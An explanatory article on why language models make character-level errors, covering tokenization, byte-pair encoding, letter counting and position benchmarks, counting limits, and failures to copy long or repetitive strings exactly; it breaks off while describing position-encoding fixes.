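# Character-Level Errors in Language Models and Their Risks in Use

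## Characters, tokens and silent errors

A character-level error is a wrong, missing, added or misplaced character in text that had to be exact. People make these errors too, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them partly because they read and write text in chunks called tokens. A token is often a whole word, and the model's input does not include the individual letters inside it. The errors are usually harmless, as when a misspelled word in an email is still readable. They are riskier when people use models to write programs, move records between databases, or draft medical and legal documents. For example, one wrong digit in an account number can send a payment to a stranger.

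### From characters to bytes

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens and turns tokens back into text. OpenAI's guide to its own tokenizer, *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), uses the example string "tiktoken is great!", which has 18 characters, including the spaces and the exclamation mark.

Computers store characters as numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all current software follows, gives each character a number called its code point. People write code points in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, so t is U+0074, the space is U+0020 and the exclamation mark is U+0021. *Announcing the Unicode Standard* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) reports a total of 172,808 characters as of version 18.0. One visible character can take several code points. The letter é may be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e plus a combining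 accent (U+0065 U+0301), and the two versions look the same on screen.

To store or send the string, a computer must turn the code points into bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) sets out the usual scheme. Code points up to U+007F, which cover unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each, with the same value as the code point. Those up to U+07FF take two bytes, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four. The 18 characters of the example therefore become 18 bytes, starting 74 69 6B.

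The Japanese character 日 ("day") takes three bytes in UTF-8. Its code point, U+65E5, is 0110010111100101 in binary. The template for three-byte characters is 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, and the sixteen binary digits replace the x's from left to right. That gives 11100110 10010111 10100101, or E6 97 A5 in hexadecimal.

Any byte that starts with 1110 must be followed by two bytes that start with 10, so the template also lets software detect when one of those two is missing. It doesn't help software detect when one valid character has replaced another. The digit 2 is byte 0x32 and the digit 3 is byte 0x33, and swapping one for the other still produces valid UTF-8.

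### Byte-pair encoding by hand

A few models read those bytes one at a time, but this makes the input much longer, so most developers first group the bytes into tokens. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on running byte-pair encoding on graphics processors, describes it as the dominant method. Byte-pair encoding began as Gage's technique for compressing data, which replaces the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes with one unused byte wherever the pair occurs, then repeats. For example, replacing aa with Z turns aaabdaaabac into ZabdZabac, and replacing ab with Y then gives ZYdZYac.

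*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the idea to words. This version merges neighboring characters into longer and longer pieces and stops after a number of merges the designer chooses. The paper includes a corpus small enough to work through on paper: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as single letters plus an end-of-word marker, shown here as a raised dot.

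Count the adjacent pairs. The pair e-s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and so do s-t and t-·. Next come w-e with eight, l-o and o-w with seven each, and so on down to e-r with two. In a tie the script of Sennrich and colleagues takes whichever pair it came across first, so e-s wins. Merge it, count again, and continue:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
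| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The pair w-e, the runner-up in the first count, is never merged. Once "es" is a token, it includes the second e in "newest", so the count for w-e drops from eight to two.

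To tokenize new text, the program splits it into letters and applies the ten merges in the same order. The word "newest" becomes one token. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, becomes low + est·. This ability to handle unseen words is the method's great attraction. If a user mistypes "newest" as "newset", the letters e and s are in the wrong order, so merges 1 to 3 do not apply and the result is five tokens instead of one, new + s + e + t + ·.

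Production tokenizers do the same thing at scale. Among the four models that Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, the vocabularies ran from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. OpenAI's encoding for GPT-4o turns the example string into six tokens (the symbol ␣ marks a space):

| Token number | Text | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | t | 74 |
| 8251 | ikt | 69 6B 74 |
| 2488 | oken | 6F 6B 65 6E |
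| 382 | ␣is | 20 69 73 |
| 2212 | ␣great | 20 67 72 65 61 74 |
| 0 | ! | 21 |

A human reader can plainly see the word "token", but a token boundary falls inside it. This encoding has also remained in use, and *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, the documentation of an independent tokenizer library, lists the GPT-5 series under it.

### Small changes, different tokens

A space or a capital letter is enough to change a word's token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the example of "red", which is token 2266 with a space before it, and "Red", which is token 7738 at the start of a sentence. These two numbers stand for the same word, but the model has to learn the connection in training.

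Typos also change how a word splits into tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "The" in lowercase is the single token 1169, but "thx" is th + x, tokens 400 and 87. "Thing" splits into T + hing, though most people would guess Th + ing.

Before any merging, a tokenizer splits the text with a fixed pattern that limits how many digits a group can contain. In the source code of *tiktoken 3.5.1*, another independent library, the limit is three digits for the GPT-4 and Llama 3 tokenizers and one digit for Qwen2's. GPT-4's pattern therefore splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. Deleting the leading 1 changes the groups to 234 and 567, so none of the original groups remains. Under Qwen2's pattern, the same deletion removes one token and leaves the other six unchanged.

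In languages other than English, token boundaries can fall inside a character. The Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう has nine characters and, in GPT-4o's encoding, eight tokens. The character 誕 is split across two tokens, while 生 and 日 share one. The same greeting took 14 tokens in the encoding OpenAI used for GPT-3, which split 日 into the bytes E6 97 and A5.

Tokenization and the character errors that depend on it vary from model to model. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has an updated tokenizer that turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. An upgrade may therefore remove an error caused by how a word was split, and may also introduce new ones.

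### From token numbers to text

What reaches the model is the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. From the numbers so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose a model is copying the dose "2.5 mg" and has just written the 2, and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 5 for the decimal point, 2 for the digit 5 and 1 for a space. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. A good model would give the decimal point a much higher probability. The software then picks a token using a setting called "temperature", which controls the randomness. At zero, it picks the most likely token. At higher settings it draws at random, and a draw at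 these probabilities would write "25" about once in twenty tries. The software adds the chosen token to the input and the model predicts the next one. This repeats until the output is complete, when the tokenizer turns the token numbers back into text.

Vieira and colleagues point out that softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, including sequences that the tokenizer itself would never produce. A wrong token is therefore always possible, even if very unlikely. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If each token has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, a string of a thousand tokens comes out entirely right about 37 percent of the time.

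The number 2488 doesn't show that its token is spelled o, k, e, n. The model has to learn the spelling from its training data, which it can do partly because the same letters appear in many contexts. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites an explanation by Kaushal and Mahowald, who attribute this learning to the varied ways related strings are split into tokens. If a word is one token in one place and three in another, the pieces provide some information about its spelling.

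Models vary in how well they spell out tokens. Hiraoka and Inui gave four models of about seven or eight billion parameters three worked examples each, then had them spell out single tokens of five or more lowercase letters. Llama 3 8B got 94.41 percent of the tokens completely right, and Amber 6.7B got 58.86 percent. The researchers also trained small classifiers to identify letters from the embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents a token at its first step. For the three models with larger vocabularies, the classifiers found the first letter more than 80 percent of the time and did worse on each later one. They were almost perfect on the output of the upper layers. So these models seem to rebuild most of a spelling during computation, when the task calls for it. These are small models from 2024 or before, so the percentages will not apply to current ones, but any model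 that processes tokens still has to learn spelling. Being able to spell a word also doesn't guarantee other skills with its letters. The seven models that Uzan and Pinter tested at temperature zero, including GPT-4o, averaged 77 percent at counting a given letter in a short string.

### Four basic errors and edit distance

Take 4719 as the correct text, say the end of an account number. There are four basic ways to get it wrong:

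| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | one character in place of another | 4718 |
| Deletion | a missing character | 479 |
| Insertion | an extra character | 47119 |
| Transposition | two neighbors in swapped order | 4791 |

Edit distance measures how far a copy is from its original. In its most common form, the Levenshtein distance, it is the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one string into the other. A grid finds it. Each cell holds the distance between the part of the original down to that row and the part of the copy up to that column. To fill a cell, take the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above to the left, plus 1 if the two characters differ and plus 0 if they match. For 4719 down the side and 4791 along the top:

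| | start | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **7** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **9** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The edit distance, 2, is in the bottom right corner. A variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of adjacent characters as a single edit and gives 1, so a published edit distance is hard to interpret without knowing which variant the researchers used. Exact match is a stricter test, which a copy passes only if its distance is zero.

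Edit distance is a poor measure of how much damage an error does. Rewording a sentence can take forty edits without changing anything that matters, while deleting the decimal point in 2.5 takes one edit and makes the number ten times larger.

### Loud and silent failure

Suppose a model writes `print("total"` in a Python program, leaving off the closing bracket. Python does not run the file and reports that the bracket is open. This is a loud failure, meaning that the process stops or produces a message, so somebody can fix the line before the error goes any further.

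Suppose a model copies a prescription for 2.5 mg into a patient's record and drops the decimal point. The record then shows 25 mg, ten times the prescribed dose. The entry is still a number with a unit, in the right field and format. This is a silent failure, an error that takes effect without any sign that something went wrong.

Whether anyone notices a character-level error depends at least as much on how the text is used as on which character is wrong. A missing bracket in an email goes unnoticed. If a missing decimal point turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg, a hospital's software will flag the error if its maximum dose for that drug is below 25 mg, but not if the maximum is 30 mg.

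Prose offers some protection against character errors because most of it is redundant. Changing one letter of "patient" can produce 175 different strings (seven positions, 25 other letters), hardly any of which are English words. A spelling checker flags the error, and a reader can repair it from the rest of the sentence. A ten-digit account number can be changed by one digit in 90 ways. Unless the bank has built in a check digit, every result is well-formed, and the correct digit can't be worked out from the other nine. Redundancy also helps the model. In ordinary prose the preceding words make the right token likely and most wrong ones unlikely, but in an arbitrary string the model can determine the next digit only from the original.

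OpenAI's help page on tokens, for example, gives the token number for " Red", with a space and a capital, as 2296 in one place and 2297 in another. Both are ordinary token numbers in sentences that read well, so a reader has to run the tokenizer to find out which one is right.

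## Spelling, counting and rearranging letters

The best-known character-level error is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but Xu and Ma (2024) recount in *LLM The Genius Paradox* that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, got the count wrong. The mistake seemed absurd in a model that could pass professional exams, and odder still because models of that generation could usually spell a word correctly.

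Spelling a word, counting one of its letters and finding a letter's position all depend on the same information. Models still do far better at some of these tasks than at others, partly because of how they get from a token to its letters.

### How a model spells a token

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers that represent a token into new ones. Hiraoka and Inui had four small models spell out single tokens and looked for the layer at which the letters become available. For each layer, they trained a classifier to predict the next letter of a spelling from that layer's numbers alone.

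In most of the models, the classifiers did moderately well on the early layers, worse on the middle ones, and much better from a certain layer on. Hiraoka and Inui call this point the "breakthrough", and in Llama 3 8B it comes about 45 percent of the way through the layers. They suggest that the middle layers identify the task and that the last layers then behave like a model that writes single characters. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also estimated how much individual neurons contributed to each correct letter. The most important neurons clustered in two places, one near the breakthrough and one near the last layer, which supports their account.

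These classifiers read the model's activations partway through a spelling. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they used an input in which the word was already followed by t and o. Near-perfect scores in the upper layers therefore don't mean that the model represents the whole spelling at once. It needs only the next letter at each step, and the letters already written indicate its position in the word.

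A model that must immediately name the fifth letter of "language" has to recover the letters and count to the fifth in one pass through its layers, without writing anything down. This would explain why, in earlier research that Hiraoka and Inui report, models that could spell a token often failed to name the letter at a given position. Writing l, a, n, g, u first splits the task into five easier steps, though models still make mistakes on these. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time, and accuracy then fell with each position but stayed above 70 percent through the fifth.

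The string's familiarity also matters. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained classifiers to recover the count of each character in a string from the layers of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. The classifiers did best on ordinary words and special symbols, worse on words with typos, and worst on random letters. Serial numbers and passwords are much more like random letters than like words.

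### Counting letters and finding positions

CharBench, the benchmark of Uzan and Pinter, shows how large the differences between tasks can be. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection, with equal coverage of each length, and wrote four kinds of question about them. The prompt told the model to answer with the final number and nothing else, so it could not spell the word out first. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 50.3 percent:

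| Task | Example (answer) | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question is the easiest of the four types. Counting a letter depends only on which letters are in the word, while a position question also depends on their order. Some of the gap may arise because the position questions count from zero, as programmers do, so a model that counts from one will be off by one. That can't be the whole explanation, because both position tasks use the same convention and the models did 11 points worse on last positions than on first ones.

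Larger models were not always more accurate. Mistral 7B counted letters correctly 72 percent of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, with ten times as many parameters, did so 62 percent of the time. Models tended to count too few occurrences of a letter and to place its last occurrence too late in the word. There was almost no overlap between the words in which different models miscounted letters. When looking for a letter's last occurrence, however, most of the models failed on many of the same words, so a second model would be less useful as a check on that task.

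### Is tokenization to blame?

The usual explanation for these errors is tokenization. If tokenization fully explained them, the way a word splits into tokens should strongly affect accuracy. Uzan and Pinter tested this by calculating correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between a word's properties and whether the answer was right.

When models counted a given letter in a word, their accuracy had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens in the word, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurs. A word with four s's is harder than a word with one, however the tokenizer splits it. But on questions about a letter's position, GPT-4o's errors were most closely tied to the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. Letters are harder to find in long tokens than in short ones, as one would expect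 if tokens hide the order of their letters.

These correlations are all weak. Even −0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in whether an answer is right. A bigger limitation is that every model tested reads tokens, so CharBench can compare words that split in different ways but can't show how well the same models would count without tokens.

Xu and Ma investigated letter-counting errors by changing the input. They gave nine models 500 English words and asked, among other things, how often a letter occurs. GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time, and the other eight were right between 27 and 61 percent of the time. They then tested three popular explanations for the errors.

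To test whether tokenization causes the counting errors, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in a separate test they gave the model the word as single-letter tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, and they concluded that tokenization is not the cause. Uzan and Pinter object that added separators make the input longer and unlike the model's training text. The test with single-letter tokens has a similar weakness, since a model trained on ordinary tokens has rarely been trained on words in that form. Xu and Ma's result does rule out the simplest version of the theory, that a model counts well once it is given the letters separately, but training on tokens may still have left the model bad at working with letters in any form.

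Another explanation is that models have seen too little character-level text. Xu and Ma tested this with a task that models do well, judging whether a film review is positive, but presented the reviews one character at a time. Accuracy dropped only slightly, which is good evidence that the models can put words back together from letters. It is weaker evidence about counting, because judging a review doesn't require counting letters.

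The last explanation comes from a mathematical argument by Yehudai and colleagues, who linked a model's ability to count to the size of its embeddings and expected words with more distinct letters to be harder. In the cleanest of their tests, Xu and Ma varied the number of distinct letters while holding word length fixed, then did the reverse. For GPT-4o and Llama 3, the number of distinct letters made no clear difference, but accuracy fell once words reached ten letters.

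Hou and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the errors primarily to tokenization. They show that DeepSeek-V3 misread the board in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, because several squares had merged into one token. A case like this shows that tokenization can cause errors, but not how many. Hou and colleagues also note that models without a fixed tokenizer still struggle with character tasks.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tokenization explains why a model has to recover the letters at all. Counting them is a further step that can go wrong even when every item is visible.

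### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested counting without any spelling. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", asked how many there were, and lengthened the row one item at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The models could not use tools such as a code interpreter and were instructed to return a single number.

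Across 205 models, the median counting capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with thinking (text that a model writes for itself before answering). Every model that gave a clear result lost count well before the test's limit of 3,000. Median capacity grew slowly, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text a typical model accepts grew about 80-fold.

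These figures replace the ones in the first version of the paper, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, from May 2026. In that version, they covered just over a hundred model variants, used a looser test that allowed small errors, and concluded that models can't reliably follow rules in general. The new version is more cautious and treats the idea that counting predicts success on long tasks as a hypothesis.

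Accuracy falls suddenly, typically from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. The wrong answers are often round numbers, or off by a round number. In one test past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, 32 of them exactly 100 too low. The same error occurred when Dai and Fan asked for the number in words, with 297 items counted as "one hundred ninety-seven". Such an answer is a silent failure because it looks as precise as a correct one.

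The number of tokens has little to do with this limit. Dai and Fan varied the item and the separator in eleven ways for 16 models, and the number of tokens per item accounted for about 1 percent of the variation within a model. But the written form mattered a good deal. Claude Sonnet 5 could count a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did.

Newer models are not always better at this, as a selection of the results shows:

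| Model | Capacity, thinking off | Capacity, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so small gaps in the table mean little. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is far too large to come from this variation. Anthropic changed the tokenizer in Opus 4.7, but the two releases also differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the cause.

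Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. Past the count at which the answers went wrong, a readout from the early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly than before, while a readout from the last layers fell. As with letters inside a token, the models had some of the information but failed to turn it into a correct answer.

In 77 models that can run with thinking on or off, the median change in capacity from turning it on was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the lack of landmarks in a row of identical items. A model can record that it has reached 40, but nothing in the row shows which item was the fortieth. When they asked models to track objects that swap places, where each step can be written down and found again, thinking raised capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor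 of 4.6.

### Practical tasks and longer thinking

A model can keep its place in a word by numbering the letters, as in "s 1, t 2, r 3", so reasoning before answering should help with most character tasks, and it does. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o scored close to 100 percent on all their word questions when they had it reason step by step first. Training a model on the task worked less well. Llama 3 rose from 34.6 to 70.4 percent at counting a given letter after training on such questions, but fell from 57.8 to 35.0 percent at counting how many different letters a word has.

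Hou and colleagues tested whether the same holds for work that people might actually give a model. Their benchmark has ten tasks:

- working out the final text from a record of keystrokes, including backspaces
- writing and reading Morse code and simple ciphers
- converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences
- restoring text in which look-alike symbols have replaced letters
- masking digits in phone, card and identity numbers
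- lining up the columns of a table
- reading a tree diagram made of slashes
- finding objects on a text map
- reading a Gomoku board
- spotting the differences between two pictures made of characters

They ran 1,700 questions on nine models. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on five of the measures:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low thinking | o4-mini, high thinking | GPT-5 |
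|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes to text | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Masking digits | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Ciphers | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Restoring altered text | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 | 91 |
| Diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |

DeepSeek-V3 answers directly, while DeepSeek-R1 and the other models in the table reason before answering. The two columns for OpenAI's o4-mini give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. With more reasoning, o4-mini did at least as well on every measure in the benchmark and sometimes far better. Reasoning also makes the output much longer. On the masking task, DeepSeek-V3 used 241 tokens per question and DeepSeek-R1 used 3,216.

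The cipher results show why the choice of measure matters. GPT-5 got only 40 percent of the strings exactly right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones. Hou and colleagues calculate similarity as one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string, so 0.96 corresponds to about four wrong characters in a hundred. That is accurate enough for a person who wants to read a message, but not for a key or a code that has to be exact.

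There is limited evidence that a model can think for too long. Hou and colleagues forced one model to use a fixed amount of thinking, by cutting it off or by inserting the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. Its results on biological sequences improved up to about 2,000 tokens of thinking and then got worse. But the model was small, with seven billion parameters, and in the main test it got none of these sequences exactly right. The results therefore reflect how close its wrong answers came, which is a poor guide to how stronger models behave. Stronger models do waste effort in individual cases. DeepSeek-R1 once spent more than 12,000 tokens going in circles over a single row of a game board.

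### Chinese and Korean

Most of this research is on English. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' performance in English, Chinese and Korean on ten tasks, such as counting the parts of a written symbol or repairing text that contains look-alike characters. The parts of a Chinese character are often characters themselves. For example, 明 ("bright") consists of 日 ("sun") and 月 ("moon"), but no tokenizer gives a model this information.

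OpenAI's o3, the best model in the comparison, scored 86.7 percent in English, 69.1 in Chinese and 67.8 in Korean. GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern, with lower scores of 39.9, 27.9 and 25.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues list less training text in Chinese and Korean, tokenizers built for alphabets, and more complex writing systems as likely causes, but their test can't separate the effects of each. The tasks also differ between languages, since taking a Chinese character apart is different from counting the letters in an English word.

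Rearranging was especially hard. One task was to reorder a sequence so that no item stayed next to either of its original neighbors. o3 succeeded 31.6 percent of the time, and nearly all the other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, scored close to zero. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the puzzle itself, because every move can break a condition that an earlier move met.

### Where current models stand

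For questions about short words, the large benchmarks' results are well out of date. The newest models tested in CharBench are from 2024, and the newest in the SubTokenTest comparison is GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 and o4-mini did well with thinking, so a current model that thinks first should count the r's in "strawberry" correctly almost every time. It is much less certain how well current models do when they answer immediately, and many everyday uses depend on quick answers.

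The counting results are more recent and include Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317 items, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 352. Developers have since released stronger models, but the median capacity grew slowly over three years, so it would be rash to assume that the limit has gone.

Language models have become better at working with ciphers. The news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped people decode historical ciphers, which is much harder than the simple substitutions that GPT-5 often got slightly wrong. This doesn't test exactness, though, because a decoded text with a few wrong characters is still readable, and the person working with the model can correct them.

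Users also don't always get the latest model. In September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode, which was running an older model, miscounted the four e's in "seventeen". The mistake therefore isn't evidence about OpenAI's best model at the time.

The most dependable method is to have the model write a program. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in coding did badly when they answered the word questions directly, but the Python programs these models wrote on request solved the tasks perfectly. The expression `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 every time, and the same method would work just as well on a row of 10,000 items. The result still depends on the string inside the quotation marks, so a model that types the string into the program itself must copy every character correctly.

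## Copying long strings and lists exactly

A model can copy a string without being able to spell it, because it only has to write the same tokens in the same order. The difficulty with a long string is keeping its place, which the model has to find again for every token it writes.

### Copying by position and by context

A model can find the next token to copy by position or by context. If it copies by position, it fetches the 41st token of the original after writing 40 tokens. If it copies by context, it searches the original for the last few tokens it wrote and writes the token that follows them there. Researchers call the parts of a model that do this "induction heads". Copying by context works well on ordinary prose, where the same run of words rarely occurs twice.

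It works badly on repetitive data. Take a list of eight sensor readings:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a model chooses each reading to copy by finding the last two it wrote in the original list and writing the one that follows. After it has written 5, 7, 5, the last two are 7 and 5. That pair occurs at positions 2 and 3, followed by a 9, and again at positions 6 and 7, followed by a 2. If the model picks the later match, it writes the 2 and stops, leaving out half the list.

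The opposite error can happen near the end. After 5, 7, 5, 9, 5, 7, 5, the last two readings are 7 and 5 again. If the model picks the earlier match, it writes 9 instead of 2 and may repeat the same four readings indefinitely. Matching on the last four readings would prevent this, because 9, 5, 7, 5 occurs only once. But if a sensor reports the same value for an hour, a match of almost any length will be ambiguous.

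Copying by position avoids the problem but is awkward for a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer gets information from earlier tokens through attention. Most models mark positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

Say the original has *n* tokens, and *b* other tokens separate it from the copy. Just before the model writes token *k* of the copy, the latest token is at position *n* + *b* + *k* − 1, counting from the start of the original. The model needs the token at position *k*, which is *n* + *b* − 1 tokens back. With three separating tokens, that is 10 tokens for the list of eight readings and 502 for a list of 500. The distance stays the same throughout one copy but changes with the length of the list, so a model can't simply learn to look back a fixed number of tokens.

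### Repetitive strings

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that large models use an unreliable mixture of the two methods. In June 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings they had designed to be hard to copy.

One task was to copy a string made of only two symbols. The researchers built some of these strings, called nested strings, by starting with one symbol and repeatedly writing the string twice with a random symbol in between, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Other strings were random, with 95 percent a's and 5 percent b's. Lengths ran from 128 to 4,095 symbols in five bands, each twice as long as the one before, with 50 strings of each kind per band. The researchers chose symbols that were single tokens for each model, so merged tokens can't explain the errors.

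The other task is closer to real work. The model received readings from a simulated physics experiment, such as a pendulum, and had to rewrite them as a Python list, as someone might before drawing a chart. The readings had two decimal places and repeated exactly every 2 to 10 values. There were 50 lists at each of four lengths: 200, 300, 400 and 500 values. The scoring compared only the numbers, not the layout.

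All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings, even though the strings were far shorter than the models' input limits. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent. These results mostly reflect quick answers, with thinking set to low for Gemini and off for DeepSeek and Qwen. Wen and colleagues give no setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. They also chose the strings to cause errors, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary text.

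A further experiment on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus provides better evidence about the cause. The researchers repeated a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters until the string was 1,000 letters long, then flipped each letter (a to b or b to a) with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 percent. The more flips a string had, the less regular it was and the more accurately the models copied it. If the models had copied purely by position, the flips should have made no difference.

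This fits the idea that matching contexts leads models to the wrong place, but it would also fit a model that continues the pattern and misses the occasional flipped letter. Exact-match scores can't distinguish these explanations, though the model relies on context in both.

Wen and colleagues also proved that a single-layer Transformer cannot copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, if its position encoding depends only on distance. They proved that two layers with RoPE are enough in principle. For any limit *ρ* above 10,000 on the overall size of the model's parameters, some setting of the parameters copies every string up to a length on the order of *ρ*² ÷ log *ρ*. Large models have dozens of layers, so their design doesn't prevent exact copying, but training apparently leads to something less reliable.

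To see what training produces, the researchers trained small models to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. Models trained only on evenly random strings copied those perfectly but did badly on lopsided ones, as expected if they were copying by context. Another small model attended partly to the markers around the string, which could help it find positions, and partly to places with similar context. On one string that it miscopied, its last layer attended to the right position but also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby. This supports the idea that models copy by a mixture of position and context, but a two-layer model is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.5.

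### Random strings are easier

In *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026), Guo, Yang and colleagues found that language models copy long random strings more accurately than repetitive ones, whereas people find random strings harder. They used strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type. They tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and at medium, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 with thinking off. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs of one letter they sometimes wrote far too much or stopped early.

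The lopsided strings of Wen and colleagues were random too, and models failed on them. Random strings differ in how much preceding text it takes to identify a position. A string of 3,000 characters has about 4.5 million pairs of positions. If its letters are drawn at random from the whole alphabet, the chance that the same five letters precede both positions in a pair is 1 in 26⁵, or about 1 in 12 million, so there will probably be no false match. An evenly random string of 0s and 1s needs about 23 preceding symbols to make false matches this unlikely, and a string with 95 percent a's needs roughly 150.

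By this reasoning, models should copy a password or access key of random characters fairly reliably. Errors should be more likely in a reference number with a long run of zeros, or a table in which many rows hold the same values.

A string of identical letters is the extreme case because copying it amounts to counting, and Dai and Fan showed that models lose count of identical items. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's, one answer ran to 79,984 characters. OpenAI's tokenizer packs b's into tokens of four. If Qwen's does the same, the answer was 19,996 tokens long, just under the researchers' limit of 20,000, and the model would probably have kept going without the limit. Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty answers across the repetitive strings and none on the random ones.

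Guo and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so as a model adds up contributions from more and more identical tokens, one more token eventually changes the total by less than the rounding error. The model's next prediction then stays the same however long the run gets, so if it correctly writes the last token in the run, it will go on to write another.

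The proof covers only models in which information about position stops changing beyond some distance. This excludes models that use RoPE, but they had similar trouble in experiments. Three small models, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, copied 97 percent of random strings near that length but only 26 percent of strings made of one repeated letter. Results differed greatly between the three models.

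### Better ways to mark position

Both groups also tried to fix the problem by changing how a model marks position. Wen and colleagues' encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and column number, and each line break starts a new row at column zero. If the original is on one line and the copy on the next, the token the model needs is always one row up and a fixed number of columns across. The distance no longer depends on the length of the string, and a single layer is enough to copy it.

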